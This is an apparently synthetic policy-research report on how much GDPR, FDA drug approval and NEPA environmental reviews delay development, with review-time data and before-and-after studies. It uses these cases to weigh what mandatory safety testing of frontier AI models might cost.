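# How much safety and compliance requirements slow technology development: the evidence from data protection, medicines and infrastructure, and what it implies for frontier AI testing

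## What the rules require and how a delay is measured

Governments require the makers of many technologies to test their products, document how they handle the risks, or wait for an official decision before they go ahead. Researchers have tried to work out how much time this takes. Three much-studied cases are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on the use of personal data; the approval of medicines by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA); and the reviews that US agencies carry out under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) before they build, fund or permit public works. The same question now arises for frontier AI models, those at or near the highest capability that developers have reached.

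Some argue that mandatory safety testing would make a leading AI developer, or the United States, lose its lead over rivals, while others argue that the effect would be trivial. Both sides cite older industries. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance cited the GDPR's compliance costs for smaller firms as a warning, VOA reported. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, blamed European technology rules for late product launches and lost investment. Advocates of testing prefer to cite the FDA. White House adviser Kevin Hassett said in May 2026 that the administration was considering an order under which developers would release AI models after showing them to be safe, "just like an FDA drug", according to Fortune (2026). Astral Codex Ten's 2025 blog essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a low estimate of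 the cost. It estimates that safety rules like those in recent California and New York bills, plus a likely next round, would add 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training a model, reducing a tenfold American advantage over China in computing power to about 9.8-fold.

### What each regime demands, and when

The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016 and has applied it since May 2018. It binds companies and public bodies that process personal data, which includes everything from collecting it to erasing it. *Innovation and the GDPR* (Martin and von Grafenstein) goes through the duties article by article. An organisation needs a legal basis for each use of data, such as the person's consent. It must fix the purpose in advance, use no more data than that purpose needs, keep the data secure, respond when people exercise their rights over it, and report breaches. It must also keep records that prove all this,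 and fines can reach €20 million or four percent of worldwide turnover. These duties last as long as the organisation handles the data, and it ordinarily needs no authority's permission to start. However, Article 35 of the GDPR (Regulation (EU) 2016/679) requires the organisation itself to assess the impact on people before it begins any processing that is likely to put their rights at high risk.

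A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States must first satisfy the FDA that the drug is safe and effective for its intended use. High-risk medical devices also need approval before sale. According to the FDA's *Drug Approval Process*, the company tests the compound on several animal species, applies to test it in humans, and runs the clinical trials. It then submits a new drug application, which has to cover the trials, the ingredients, the animal studies, the drug's behaviour in the body, and its manufacture and packaging (FDA, *How do I go about getting a drug approved?*). Agency staff evaluate the results before the drug goes on sale. *FDA Drug Approval* (2020), by the congressional auditor GAO, describes the timetable for this last stage. The FDA aims to finish a standard review in ten months and a priority review, mostly for drugs that would greatly improve the treatment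 of a serious condition, in six. It allows two more months for an active ingredient that is new to the US market, and may add three if the company submits major new material during the review.

NEPA, enacted in 1969, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a "major federal action" before deciding on it. Private projects such as mines and pipelines can come under the act because these actions include permits, licences and funding for other people's projects. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025), more than 100,000 federal actions a year fall under the act, and very few get a long review. Some 95 percent or more belong to categories that agencies have already judged harmless in normal circumstances. About 4 percent get an environmental assessment, a shorter study generally limited to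 75 pages and one year. The remaining 1 percent or less get an environmental impact statement (EIS), which has a limit of 150 to 300 pages and which the agency generally has two years to finish. The EIS must weigh reasonable alternatives. Under the amended act, as published by the Department of Energy (2025), the lead agency must also consult every federal body with legal jurisdiction or special expertise. An agency may still approve a damaging project once it has studied the damage, because NEPA, in the Supreme Court's words, "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action".

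### Four ways a rule slows development

A rule can hold back a technology by making developers wait for approval, adding to their work, discouraging them from starting projects, or leaving them unsure what the authorities will accept. Each effect leaves different evidence, so a study designed to detect one can easily miss the others.

A gate is a step that a developer must finish before the next may begin. The FDA has one before the first human trial and another before sale, and NEPA requires one before a federal decision. Gates are the easiest of the four to observe because agencies usually record when a review starts and ends. Those dates show how long the review took, but a researcher also needs the project's own schedule to learn how long the review delayed the project.

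Overhead is the money and staff that go into compliance, as a share of the cost of development. It can be detected in cost accounts and surveys of firms. It causes delay only where a firm cannot solve the problem by hiring, for instance because the engineers who write the safety documentation would otherwise be building the product. Astral Codex Ten estimates overhead. It guesses that two nonprofit testing groups have budgets of $5 million and $15 million a year, allows $25 million for a large company to do the same work, and compares that with a training run costing $25 billion to $75 billion. The result is a thousandth or less. People at AI companies responded that most of the burden would lie in complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested a total of 1 percent of training costs. That figure counts delay as money, so it doesn't show how long the delay would be. A company could spend 1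 percent of its training budget on compliance and lose either two days or two months.

Deterrence covers the projects and investments that never happen because of a requirement. Review times cannot capture it, because a project that never began has no start date. Researchers look for it by counting products, firms or investment deals in places with and without the rule, or by asking firms what they gave up. For example, the German digital-industry association BitKom asks firms in its surveys whether the GDPR made innovation projects fail or kept them from trying such projects. However, a manager may blame the law for a project that would have failed anyway. In Hyperdimensional's *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI*, the policy writer Dean Ball expects that if states require businesses to write an assessment before they use AI in certain decisions, many will decline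 to adopt it, and that the loss of customers could weaken frontier developers too. Even the Astral Codex Ten essay, which treats safety testing as cheap, accepts this point about rules on the *users* of AI.

A developer that does not know what will count as compliance may wait for guidance, prepare far more evidence than necessary, or drop the idea. The GDPR creates this kind of uncertainty because it lays down broad principles and leaves each organisation to work out what they mean for its own case. Martin and von Grafenstein think that legal uncertainty and perceived prohibitions block the use and sharing of data more than any rise in its price does. In one of their examples, economists at a large European public institution wanted to collect prices from the web. They had to accept limits that damaged the quality of their data, in case they accidentally picked up personal information from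 product reviews. Interviews and surveys can reveal the effects of uncertainty, as can comparing the first products of a new kind with later ones, which reach the regulator after it has decided what it requires. In most other data, uncertainty appears only as a longer review, a bigger legal bill or a missing project.

### Why a review clock differs from a delay

A review clock is the recorded time between the official start and end of a required review, regardless of what else was happening during it. A delay is how much later something happens than it would have without the requirement. The two can differ greatly, but people often quote the clock as if it were the delay.

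Suppose a company finishes building a product and then needs 20 days to prepare the launch by writing documentation, setting up servers and briefing customers. A new rule requires a 30-day safety check, which can begin on the day the product is finished. The check overlaps with launch preparation for 20 days, so it delays the launch by only 10 days, from day 20 to day 30. If launch preparation had taken 35 days, the check would have caused no delay.

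The review time can also leave out part of the delay. If the same company needs 12 days to put together a test file before the official check can start, the launch slips to day 42. The check still takes 30 days, but the delay is now 22 days. This matters a great deal for drugs, because the FDA's ten-month target starts after the clinical trials are over. If a company ran some of those trials only because the agency insists on them, the time they took is part of the delay but isn't counted in the review time.

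The measured length of a review depends on the start and end points used. The U.S. Code gives an agency two years to complete an EIS, starting from the earliest of three events: the agency determines that the act requires a statement, tells an applicant that a right-of-way application is complete, or issues a public notice that it intends to prepare a statement. The White House Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) measures from the notice of intent to the record of decision, which the agency issues after the final EIS to announce its choice. A review could therefore meet the legal deadline and still take more than two years in the CEQ data.

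Both large collections of review times also leave out reviews that never finished, including those that sponsors abandoned because they ran out of money or patience. CEQ compiled timelines for 1,276 statements that agencies completed from 2010 to 2018 and followed with a decision by June 2019. GAO analysed 637 drug applications from fiscal years 2014 to 2018 and excluded any that the company withdrew before the FDA had finished its review.

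### Comparing places with and without the rule

Where no clock exists, as for most of the GDPR, researchers usually use a method called difference-in-differences. They measure a group that the rule affects and a group that it does not, before and after the rule begins, and compare how much each group changed.

Suppose that firms in Region A launched 100 apps in the year before a privacy law and 104 in the year after, while launches in Region B, which has no such law, rose from 100 to 112. If A would otherwise have grown as B did, it would have reached 112 as well. The estimated effect of the law is the change in A minus the change in B, which is 4 minus 12, or a loss of 8 launches. Region A's figures alone would not show this loss, because launches there still rose.

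The estimate depends on that assumption, which can fail if something else happens at the same date. Suppose 5 of Region B's 12 extra launches came from an AI boom that didn't reach Region A, for reasons unrelated to privacy law. Without the boom, B would have reached 107, so the law reduced A's launches by only 3. Martin and von Grafenstein raise this objection to a study that found European firms falling behind American ones in their use of cloud computing after May 2018. American investment in AI more than doubled between 2018 and 2020 while Europe's stagnated or fell, and AI needs a great deal of cloud computing. They add that the study found the largest drop among manufacturers, who have little reason to handle more personal data than software firms do.

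The comparison also fails if the rule affects the control group. Many American companies sell in Europe, and some apply European standards everywhere, a pattern that legal scholars call the "Brussels Effect". If the law also prevented 3 launches in Region B, B would have reached 115 without it, and the true loss in A is 11, not the estimated 8. The method can also overstate the loss. If the law pushed 4 launches out of A and into B, A lost 4, but the estimate is still 8 because each departure is counted twice. Timing can distort the comparison too, because firms had two years' notice of the GDPR, and any that adapted early did so in what most studies treat as the "before" period.

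A difference-in-differences estimate also gives a number of missing launches, not a length of delay. Eight missing launches may be eight products that came out a year late or eight that nobody will build, and the counts alone cannot show which until more years have passed.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

One reason to use these regimes as comparisons is that policymakers already do. FDA-style testing for AI has supporters inside and outside government, and an opinion piece in Tech Policy Press cites clinical trials as the reason not to let AI companies judge their own products. *Comments to the Office of Science and Technology Policy*, a submission on AI regulation from the free-market group Reason Foundation, uses NEPA as an example of a review process that grew until it mostly delayed worthwhile projects. A better reason is that the three regimes together cover all four mechanisms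 and have long records, which frontier AI lacks.

Medicines have a longer product cycle than AI models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory pipeline. A ten-month review is about a ninth of that. AI developers release new frontier models within months of each other, so a review of the same length could last longer than a model stays at the frontier. Delays measured in medicine, whether as a percentage or in months, therefore cannot be applied to AI without first asking how much of the work would overlap.

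The number of firms differs just as much. The GDPR reaches nearly every organisation of any size in Europe, and the FDA gets well over a hundred new drug applications a year. Frontier testing would cover a handful of developers. Amodei's proposal applies only to models above a threshold of computing power, and Fortune reported that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed a little over 40 evaluations by May 2026. With so few cases, and with most models going on sale in many countries at once, a difference-in-differences study would have little to compare. For AI, the useful evidence on gates is therefore dated records for individual models.

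The rules also differ in what they review. The GDPR concerns a use of data, so a firm can often comply by changing what it does with the data while its product stays on sale. NEPA concerns a federal decision, often about a building project at a particular site, and the builder has to wait. A frontier model is a product, so the FDA is the closest match, though not a very close one. Lyons, drawing on his colleague Bronwyn Howell, argues that a drug's chemistry is fixed and its risks measurable, whereas a language model's behaviour emerges from billions of parameters and an almost endless range of inputs. If so, uncertainty about what counts as passing would be a bigger problem for AI testing than for drug review. Amodei's answer is to have outside testers look at only four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up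 the other three.

Requiring approval before sale also holds back AI developers less than drug companies. A drug company earns nothing from an unapproved drug, but an AI developer can use an unreleased model to help build the next one. Rules that cover only release would cause a release delay, which holds back public availability, but might not slow research. Newer proposals go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the law to include speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, but he rejects a general pause because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Such limits would cause a research delay, which holds back the next model and directly reduces a developer's lead.

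## Records of how long drug and environmental reviews take

The FDA reports every year on how quickly it reviews drug applications, and CEQ has published figures on environmental impact statements since 2018. The drug figures are stable and easy to interpret because the FDA nearly always takes about as long as it has promised. The figures for impact statements are harder to interpret because they range from 2.2 to 4.5 years, and more than half of that gap comes from differences in how the time is measured.

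### Drug reviews last about as long as their targets

Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees towards the cost of FDA reviews, and in return the agency commits to acting on 90 percent of applications by target dates. The dates depend on the drug. They are two months later for an active ingredient new to the US market, because the official clock starts only after a 60-day period in which staff check whether the application is complete enough to review. This table gives the targets in months from the day the FDA receives the application, based on the rules that GAO sets out.

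| Type of application | Standard | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Known active ingredient | 10 | 6 |
| New active ingredient | 12 | 8 |
| New active ingredient, with major new material during the review | 15 | 11 |

Actual times have stayed close to these numbers for a decade. FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 gives the median time from receipt to first approval in each year since 2016. The median for priority drugs never exceeded 8.0 months. The median for standard drugs was between 10.2 and 12.0 months in every year except fiscal 2023, when it jumped to 15.0. The FDA attributes the jump partly to an unusually large share of drugs with new ingredients, many of which also had a three-month extension, enough to lengthen a 12-month review to 15 months. The fiscal 2025 medians are 8.0 months for priority drugs and 12.0 for standard drugs, though the figures for the latest three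 years are still estimates.

Outside researchers get similar results. Nikitin, Fahim and colleagues, in *Determinants of FDA Review Duration for Novel Therapeutics*, found medians of 240 days for priority drugs and 365 days for standard ones in their 2019 cohort, almost exactly eight and twelve months. For novel products approved in 2024, the median was 11.7 months, according to the trade press article *US FDA's Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year* in Pink Sheet. That figure combines priority and standard drugs, so it shouldn't be compared with either target. The FDA's biologics centre had a shorter median (10.6 months) than its drugs centre (11.8) because more of the biologics centre's applications had priority status and fewer needed a second round.

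In GAO's sample of 637 applications, FDA staff finished 97 percent of first reviews on time. GAO then used a regression to estimate how much of the variance in review times was associated with three factors: the target date, the number of special programmes for serious diseases that the drug qualified for, and the FDA division that did the review. Together they accounted for 85 percent of the variance. Taken alone, the target date accounted for 82 percent, and each of the other two accounted for less than 25 percent.

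Review times differed widely between divisions before GAO adjusted for the kinds of drug each one handled. The median review in the anti-infective division, for instance, was about two months shorter than in the division for stomach and bowel disease. After the adjustment, most divisions were within two weeks of each other, though the cancer and blood-disease divisions were two to three weeks faster than the rest. Qualifying for one special programme was associated with a review 7 days shorter, and qualifying for two or three with one 17 days shorter.

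The length of a drug review mostly reflects a deadline that the FDA agreed to in advance, so it is a poor guide to how much work the review needs. GAO's data are consistent both with staff filling the time they have and with the targets being a fair estimate of the work. If an AI testing rule worked the same way, its time limit would largely determine how long the tests took.

When most drugs win approval on the first attempt, the median drug is one of them, so the median also gives little idea of how long the others took. When the FDA turns an application down, the company can fix the problems and apply again, which starts a new round with a target of two or six months. The recorded time for these drugs includes the months the company spent on its reply. Of the applications from fiscal 2024, 76 percent of priority drugs and 68 percent of standard ones have so far won approval in the first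 round. For standard drugs from fiscal 2020, the share was only 50 percent.

The record for 2025 is less clear. FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) counts 46 novel drugs that the drugs centre approved in calendar 2025, 44 of them by their target date and 39 in the first round of review. Analysts at RBC Capital Markets, as reported by PharmaVoice, found that the agency missed 11 percent of its review deadlines that year, compared with about 4 percent usually. In 2025 the agency also had mass layoffs and leadership departures, and the government shut down. Both counts could be right, because the FDA's covers only approved drugs and so leaves out applications still waiting past their target dates. Staffing had not recovered by November 2026, when the agency had more than 1,000 open jobs (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

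The FDA is trying to cut review times from 10–12 months to one or two with a new voucher for companies that serve national health priorities. The first approval under it, in 2025, helped to relaunch an established antibiotic, Augmentin XR, so it barely tested whether staff can assess an unfamiliar drug that fast.

### The review as a share of drug development

If the regulatory pipeline takes seven to eight years, as Amodei estimates, a 12-month standard review takes up 12.5 to 14 percent of that time, compared with about 11 percent for ten months alone. An 8-month priority review takes up 8 to 10 percent. Amodei's figure is a round estimate, so these shares are accurate to within a few percentage points at best. For example, if the review came on top of the seven to eight years, the standard share would be 11 to 12.5 percent.

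A company spends an eighth of development waiting for the FDA's decision. Clinical trials take up most of the rest, and regulation affects their length too. According to GAO, the FDA has typically wanted evidence from two adequate and well-controlled trials, so a company that would otherwise have run only one loses the time the other takes. But a company that uses the review period to build up stock and train its sales staff may lose less than the full twelve months.

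Critics of the FDA tend to overlook the time companies take to apply for approval after their last trial. *Is FDA Too Slow?* (Mezher, 2017) describes a study in The BMJ by Thomas Marciniak, a retired FDA team leader, and Victor Serebruany of Johns Hopkins University, which covered the 15 new heart and kidney drugs that the FDA reviewed between 2011 and 2015. After finishing the last of the main trials, companies took an average of 12 months to apply, with a median of eight. The FDA then took an average of ten months, two fewer than the companies, with seven for the scientific review and three for managers to decide.

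Companies' times also varied far more, with a standard deviation of 12 months, against two months for the scientific review and one for the decision. The makers of the blood thinners Eliquis and Xarelto applied four months after their trials ended, while the maker of the heart drug Corlanor took 51 months. This suggests that some companies could have moved much faster. But the sample is small, and regulation also affects the months before an application, since companies spend much of that time analysing data and writing up the trials for the FDA. Applications that needed a second round took 50 to 100 percent longer to win approval. Marciniak and Serebruany thought it was hard to assign blame for that, because the company should have spotted the problems, but closer contact with the FDA might have solved them in the first round.

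### Why impact statements take 2.2 years or 4.5

The widely quoted figure of 4.5 years for an environmental impact statement comes from the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2018)* (2020). The lower figures come from the council's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), which covers 1,903 statements. Both reports measure from the notice of intent, but they use different end points and present different averages first.

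| Statements finished in | Clock stops at | Median (years) | Mean (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2018 | Record of decision | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 2010–2018 | Final statement | 3.2 | about 4.1 |
| 2021–2024 | Record of decision | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| 2021–2024 | Final statement | 2.4 | not given |
| 2024 | Final statement | 2.2 | not given |

The mean is higher than the median because a few extremely long reviews raise the mean but barely affect the median. Of the 1,903 statements, agencies finished 118 within a year and another 424 within two, but 15 took between 13 and 14 years, and two in the older data took 21 and 25 years. CEQ now prefers the median as a guide to the typical statement, which is reasonable. But someone planning a large project also has to consider the chance of a very long review, and a quarter of the statements in the 2010–2018 data took more than six years.

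The end point matters less, because the median gap between the final statement and the decision is 2.8 months. CEQ's regulations required a wait of only 30 days, so something other than the rules usually delayed the decision. CEQ changed its measure to end at the final statement for that reason, and because the two-year limit Congress set in 2023 ends there.

Changes in the measure account for 1.3 years of the 2.3-year difference between the 4.5-year and 2.2-year figures, and the remaining year is a real reduction in the typical time. For 2010–2018, the mean time to the decision was 4.5 years and the median was 3.5. The median time to the final statement was 3.2 years in that period, 2.4 years for statements finished in 2021–2024, and 2.2 years for those finished in 2024 alone. The slow cases have improved less. Measured the same way, the mean time to a decision fell only from 4.5 years to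 3.8.

Even that real reduction is hard to interpret, because CEQ groups statements by the year they finished. Suppose an agency begins ten statements in 2022, and five take two years while five take six. The 2024 figures will include the five quick ones, along with slow statements begun in 2018, but the slow five from 2022 will not appear until 2028. The 2024 median is therefore representative only if the agency began about as many statements in 2018 as in 2022 and handled them in the same way. CEQ recommends a "survival analysis", which follows every statement begun in a given year and allows for the unfinished ones. The mix of projects can also shift the median. Between 2010 and 2018 the Federal Highway Administration averaged 7.4 years per statement and the Forest Service 3.3, so a year with fewer highway projects would look faster even if no agency had sped up.

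The two-year limit seems to have less influence on how long environmental reviews take than the FDA's targets have on drug reviews. Agencies finished 41 percent of the 2024 environmental impact statements within two years, up from 24 percent in 2019. Many of the 2024 statements began before the limit existed, so these figures are not yet a test of it. Still, Bagley (2026), in *The Costs of Federal Permitting*, expects time limits to achieve little because he thinks agencies do most of the extra work to protect themselves against lawsuits.

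Figures for 2025 and 2026 are less complete. The *NEPA EIS Dashboard* (2026) extends the list from the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) with later filings, using the record of decision as its end point, but some of the new entries lack a notice date, so their durations can't be calculated. Comparisons over time will also get harder. CEQ's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) finalized the withdrawal of the rules that had given all agencies a common procedure. Since July 2025, a project's sponsor has also been able to pay 125 percent of the cost of a review to have the statement done in one year. If enough sponsors pay, the median will fall even if everyone else waits as long as before.

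The confusion over averages continues in the new debate. In June 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed changes to its own procedures and contrasted an average of about four years with a two-year deadline. Johansson (2026), in *Proposed NEPA Revisions Draw Divided Responses*, points out that this compares a reported average with a proposed limit and is no evidence that reviews have become faster. The four-year figure is close to CEQ's mean of 3.8 years to the record of decision. The statutory limit applies to the final statement, and the median time to that point had already fallen to 2.4 years.

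### Most environmental reviews are far shorter

Full impact statements may make up much less than the one percent of NEPA reviews usually cited. CEQ's data include 1,903 of them, about 127 a year, or roughly one in 800 federal actions under the act, but leave out supplements to earlier statements and statements that one agency adopts from another.

Nobody has complete government-wide figures for the shorter forms of environmental review. The best recent evidence is on energy. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026), a study for the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, analysed a public collection of documents from about 32,000 energy-related reviews. Agencies had placed 91 percent of them in categories they treat as harmless, known as categorical exclusions. An exclusion takes days or weeks.

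Environmental assessments, the middle form of review, take about a year. Zapatka and Landau give a median of 10 months for low-carbon energy projects, compared with 33 months for full statements. Elsewhere they give 421 days, almost 14 months, for a standard assessment. The two figures are hard to reconcile, probably because the documents often lack a start or end date, so each calculation could use only some of them. The Department of Transportation reports an average of 9.6 months for assessments that it both began and finished between 2021 and 2023. That sample excludes any that took more than three years, so the true average is probably higher.

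If 95 percent of reviews last two weeks, 4 percent last a year and 1 percent last 26 months, taking the middle of these ranges, the average review takes about five weeks and the median review takes two. In terms of time alone, NEPA is therefore a minor burden for most of the actions it covers.

Counts of environmental reviews do not show how much review slows construction, and they make the burden look small because each review counts the same, whatever the size of the project. Many exclusions cover administrative tasks or research grants that involve no construction, while one long review can hold up a power line that serves a whole region. Among solar projects, those with more generating capacity were more likely to get a full environmental impact statement. An estimate of lost time would have to weight each review by the project it held up, and the available records do not allow that.

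### What the dates leave out

The measured review time leaves out some of the work and includes time when nobody was working. Some agencies publish the notice of intent only after months of gathering data and consulting other bodies, and some require the applicant to supply environmental studies first. None of this work counts towards the 2.2 years. A deadline that runs from the notice gives agencies a reason to do more of the work before publishing the notice. In Zapatka and Landau's figures, "tiered" statements, which build on an earlier study of a whole region or programme, took a median of 593 days, against 1,087 for standard ones, but the 593 days exclude the time the agency spent on the earlier study.

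Agencies can also suspend a review for a year because the money ran out or the sponsor changed the plan, and the pause still counts toward the review's recorded length. CEQ does not correct for these pauses because agencies do not announce them consistently. One environmental impact statement often serves several laws, including those on endangered species and clean water, and repealing NEPA would not remove the work those other laws require.

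CEQ's data also do not record how much a review overlaps with other preparations, such as raising money and ordering equipment. Zapatka and Landau note that financing, staffing and supply chains also affect when projects finish, and they did not test whether NEPA caused any of the delays.

Bagley argues that even if every permitting law disappeared, officials might still do many of the same studies, voluntarily or because of other legal duties. He nonetheless thinks the evidence as a whole, including developers' reports and studies of state permitting laws, strongly supports the view that federal permitting substantially hinders building. He does not think anyone can yet reliably quantify the effect.

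The records also omit deterred projects and, Bagley notes, the changes developers make in advance because they expect a burdensome review. About 95 percent of US solar capacity is on private land, where NEPA usually does not apply. Some developers chose private land because it suited them, and others may have chosen it to avoid a federal review. If a developer gave up a better site on federal land for that reason, no agency opened a file on it, and these figures do not include the cost of the worse site.

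## Before-and-after studies of European data protection law

Economists who study the GDPR try to measure the projects that nobody started, which review records leave out. They count funding deals, apps, clinical trials or patents, mostly with difference-in-differences designs, and usually find less activity in Europe than the comparison predicts. But the estimates range from about 1 percent for AI patents to 39 percent for drug companies' research spending, and some of the best-known studies have serious faults.

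### Venture capital

The most developed work concerns venture capital. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman studied funding deals from January 2014 to April 2019, using the Crunchbase and VentureXpert databases. After May 2018, EU ventures closed 26.1 percent fewer deals a month relative to American ones, according to a summary by the journal's publisher, INFORMS (2021). Comparing EU ventures with those outside both the EU and the United States gave similar results. The gap was wider for ventures that depend heavily on data (31 percent), for those up to three years old (30.3 percent) and for early-stage deals (34 percent). This pattern makes a general slump in European investment a less likely explanation, since a data law should affect such companies most.

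The timing also fits. The published article, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, reports much smaller effects for the two years between the law's adoption and its application. Investment in consumer-facing ventures had already dropped by then, while business-facing ventures lost deals only once the law applied. Jia told INFORMS that some investors may have held back because nobody knew what forms of compliance the authorities would accept.

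The size of the estimate depends on the sample. In a first draft called *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018) used only deals from July 2017 to September 2018. They found 17.6 percent fewer deals a week and a 39.6 percent fall in the size of the average deal. Their "before" period covered only the ten months before the law took effect, when some investors may have been rushing deals through and others already waiting.

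*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter design called a triple difference. It compares industries that rely heavily on data with industries that don't, in both Europe and the United States. Suppose that deals in Europe's data-heavy industries fell from 100 to 85 while deals in its other industries stayed at 100. If American data-heavy industries gained 5 relative to other American industries over the same period, the estimated effect would be minus 15 minus 5, or minus 20. A recession that hit all European industries equally would not distort this estimate, but it would distort a simple comparison between Europe and the United States.

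With this design, the economists found a 19.2 percent relative decline in Europe's data-heavy industries in funding rounds that included American investors but no European ones.

| Version | Period | What it compares | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 draft | July 2017 to September 2018 | All deals per week, EU against US | 17.6% |
| 2021 article | January 2014 to April 2019 | All deals per month, EU against US | 26.1% |
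| 2025 paper, current version | 2014 to 2019 | Rounds with US investors and no EU ones, in data-heavy industries against others, EU against US | 19.2% |

The 19.2 percent decline does not measure lost funding, because an American investor who used to back Berlin startups alone and now brings in a French partner adds to it, even though the startups still get their money. An earlier version of the same paper, by Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), used a simpler design and found that joint American and European deals in EU ventures became more common after the law, usually with a European investor in the lead. These deals made up for part of the American retreat. The startups certainly lost American investors willing to lead, who do most of the checking before a deal and often supply advice and contacts afterwards.

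New companies seem to have suffered most. First funding rounds in the EU fell 17.8 percent after the law began to apply, according to a Competition Policy International article by the same economists as the 2021 article. The fall was 22.7 percent for consumer-facing ventures and 12.4 percent for business-facing ones, and foreign investors pulled back more than twice as much as domestic ones. A company that misses its first round may never make a product, so the fall in first rounds comes closest of all the investment figures to measuring deterrence.

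### Apps, websites and cloud computing

Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022) studied Google's Play Store, the main shop for Android apps. They found that about a third of the apps left around 2018 and that the arrival of new ones fell by half, and they attributed both changes to the GDPR. Martin and von Grafenstein, citing Kollnig and Binns, doubt that the law was the cause. In the same period, Google changed its review process for reasons unrelated to privacy and purged low-quality apps. Europe also brings in less than 18 percent of Play Store revenue, so few developers had reason to leave the shop entirely because of a European law. The strongest objection is that Apple's App Store had no comparable exodus, although the GDPR binds its developers just as much. Until someone can separate the effects of Google's own changes from those of the GDPR, the halving of new apps is weak evidence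 that the law kept new products off the market.

The data on websites are better, and the shock there was mostly temporary. In the studies that Martin and von Grafenstein review, European sites' use of outside web tools, such as advertising and analytics software, fell about 15 percent just after May 2018 and had largely recovered by the end of the year. Cookies set by outside companies on European news sites dropped from about 87 to 32, then rose to 58. Several studies find that visits and online revenue fell 5 to 15 percent compared with unaffected sites. Part of that fall is an artefact, because the counts leave out visitors who refuse tracking.

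Demirer and colleagues (2024) studied firms' use of a global cloud-computing provider. By 2020, its European customers were storing 26 percent less data and using 15 percent less computing than its American customers, after adjusting for earlier trends. The economists estimated from the shift in the balance between storage and computing that the GDPR had raised the cost of data for European firms by about 20 percent.

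That 20 percent estimate depends on the doubtful assumption that the law raised the price of storing data more than the price of computing with it, so that firms economised on storage. Martin and von Grafenstein object that the GDPR regulates the processing of data, which includes computation, so it gives firms no reason to replace storage with computation. The American AI boom and the odd concentration of the effect among manufacturers are further reasons to doubt the estimate. European demand for cloud services also quadrupled between mid-2018 and mid-2022. The gap between the two groups of customers is probably real, but nobody has shown how much of it the law caused.

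Frey and Presidente (2024) linked exposure to the GDPR with lower profits. They also found that firms did more research on compliance technology, while their total number of new patents did not change. Lower profits leave less money for new projects, but they are not evidence that any project ran late. Using survey data on German firms up to 2020, Blind, Niebel and Rammer found no fall in total innovation, but firms earned 0.9 percent less from products new to the market and 1.8 percent more from products new only to the firm. Martin and von Grafenstein suspect that much of the increase came from reworking existing products to comply, which counts as innovation in the statistics although customers may not pay more for the result.

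### Clinical trials and drug research

Sukhun Kang and Jennifer Kao compared drug companies that did more of their research in Europe before the law with those that did less. The companies with more European research ran about 18 percent fewer Phase II trials after the law took effect, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unintentionally, EU Data Protections Impede Development of New Medicines*. Phase II is the middle stage of testing, when researchers look for signs that a drug works in patients. The drop was immediate and persisted. The economists' abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *GDPR is worse than you had thought* (2025), adds that these companies enrolled fewer patients at fewer sites. They also formed fewer new partnerships, while working slightly more with existing partners. The loss of partnerships was concentrated among younger companies, and size made little difference.

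Comparing firms within one industry removes some of the problems of the cloud study, since an AI boom in America should not by itself lead a company with many European sites to run fewer drug trials. But the pandemic disrupted trials everywhere from 2020, and if it disrupted European hospitals more than others, the exposed companies would have lost more trials for that reason too. The pandemic cannot have caused a drop in 2018 and 2019, so the early part of the effect is more trustworthy.

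Koski's *Privacy Regulation and R&D Investments* (2025) gives a much larger estimate. It follows the world's biggest research spenders in medicine and biotechnology from 2013 to 2023, as different countries brought in strict privacy laws. In the fourth year after such a law, the affected firms were spending about 39 percent less on research, and smaller firms and those without foreign affiliates cut more. For European firms the fourth year is 2022, so the estimate covers the whole pandemic, when medical research budgets changed for many reasons. It is also hard to reconcile with the much smaller effects that most other studies found, and it deserves less weight than the trial figures until other researchers reproduce it.

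Other evidence on medical research is thin. Martin and von Grafenstein reject an earlier study which argued that trials had moved out of Europe. The study fitted one straight line to seven years of uneven data, made no allowance for Covid, and grouped EU countries with countries whose privacy laws the EU accepts as adequate. Trials in those other countries fell from early 2018 while trials in the EU only levelled off, the opposite of what the GDPR would produce. They also describe a study of medical registries in Finland, which found that research declined after a 2020 national law on the reuse of health data but not after the GDPR. Some of the burden that people attribute to the GDPR in medicine therefore comes from national rules.

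### AI patents and AI companies

Two papers study AI directly, and both count patents. *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world* (Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau, 2025) uses 559,962 American AI patents from 48 countries between 2000 and 2019. It compares EU members with countries whose privacy laws the French data protection authority rated as less strict, and leaves out six countries with laws nearly as strict as Europe's, including Japan, South Korea and Israel. EU members produced fewer AI patents than the comparison predicts. The shortfall was larger in countries where people tend to avoid uncertainty or defer to authority, and smaller in more individualist ones.

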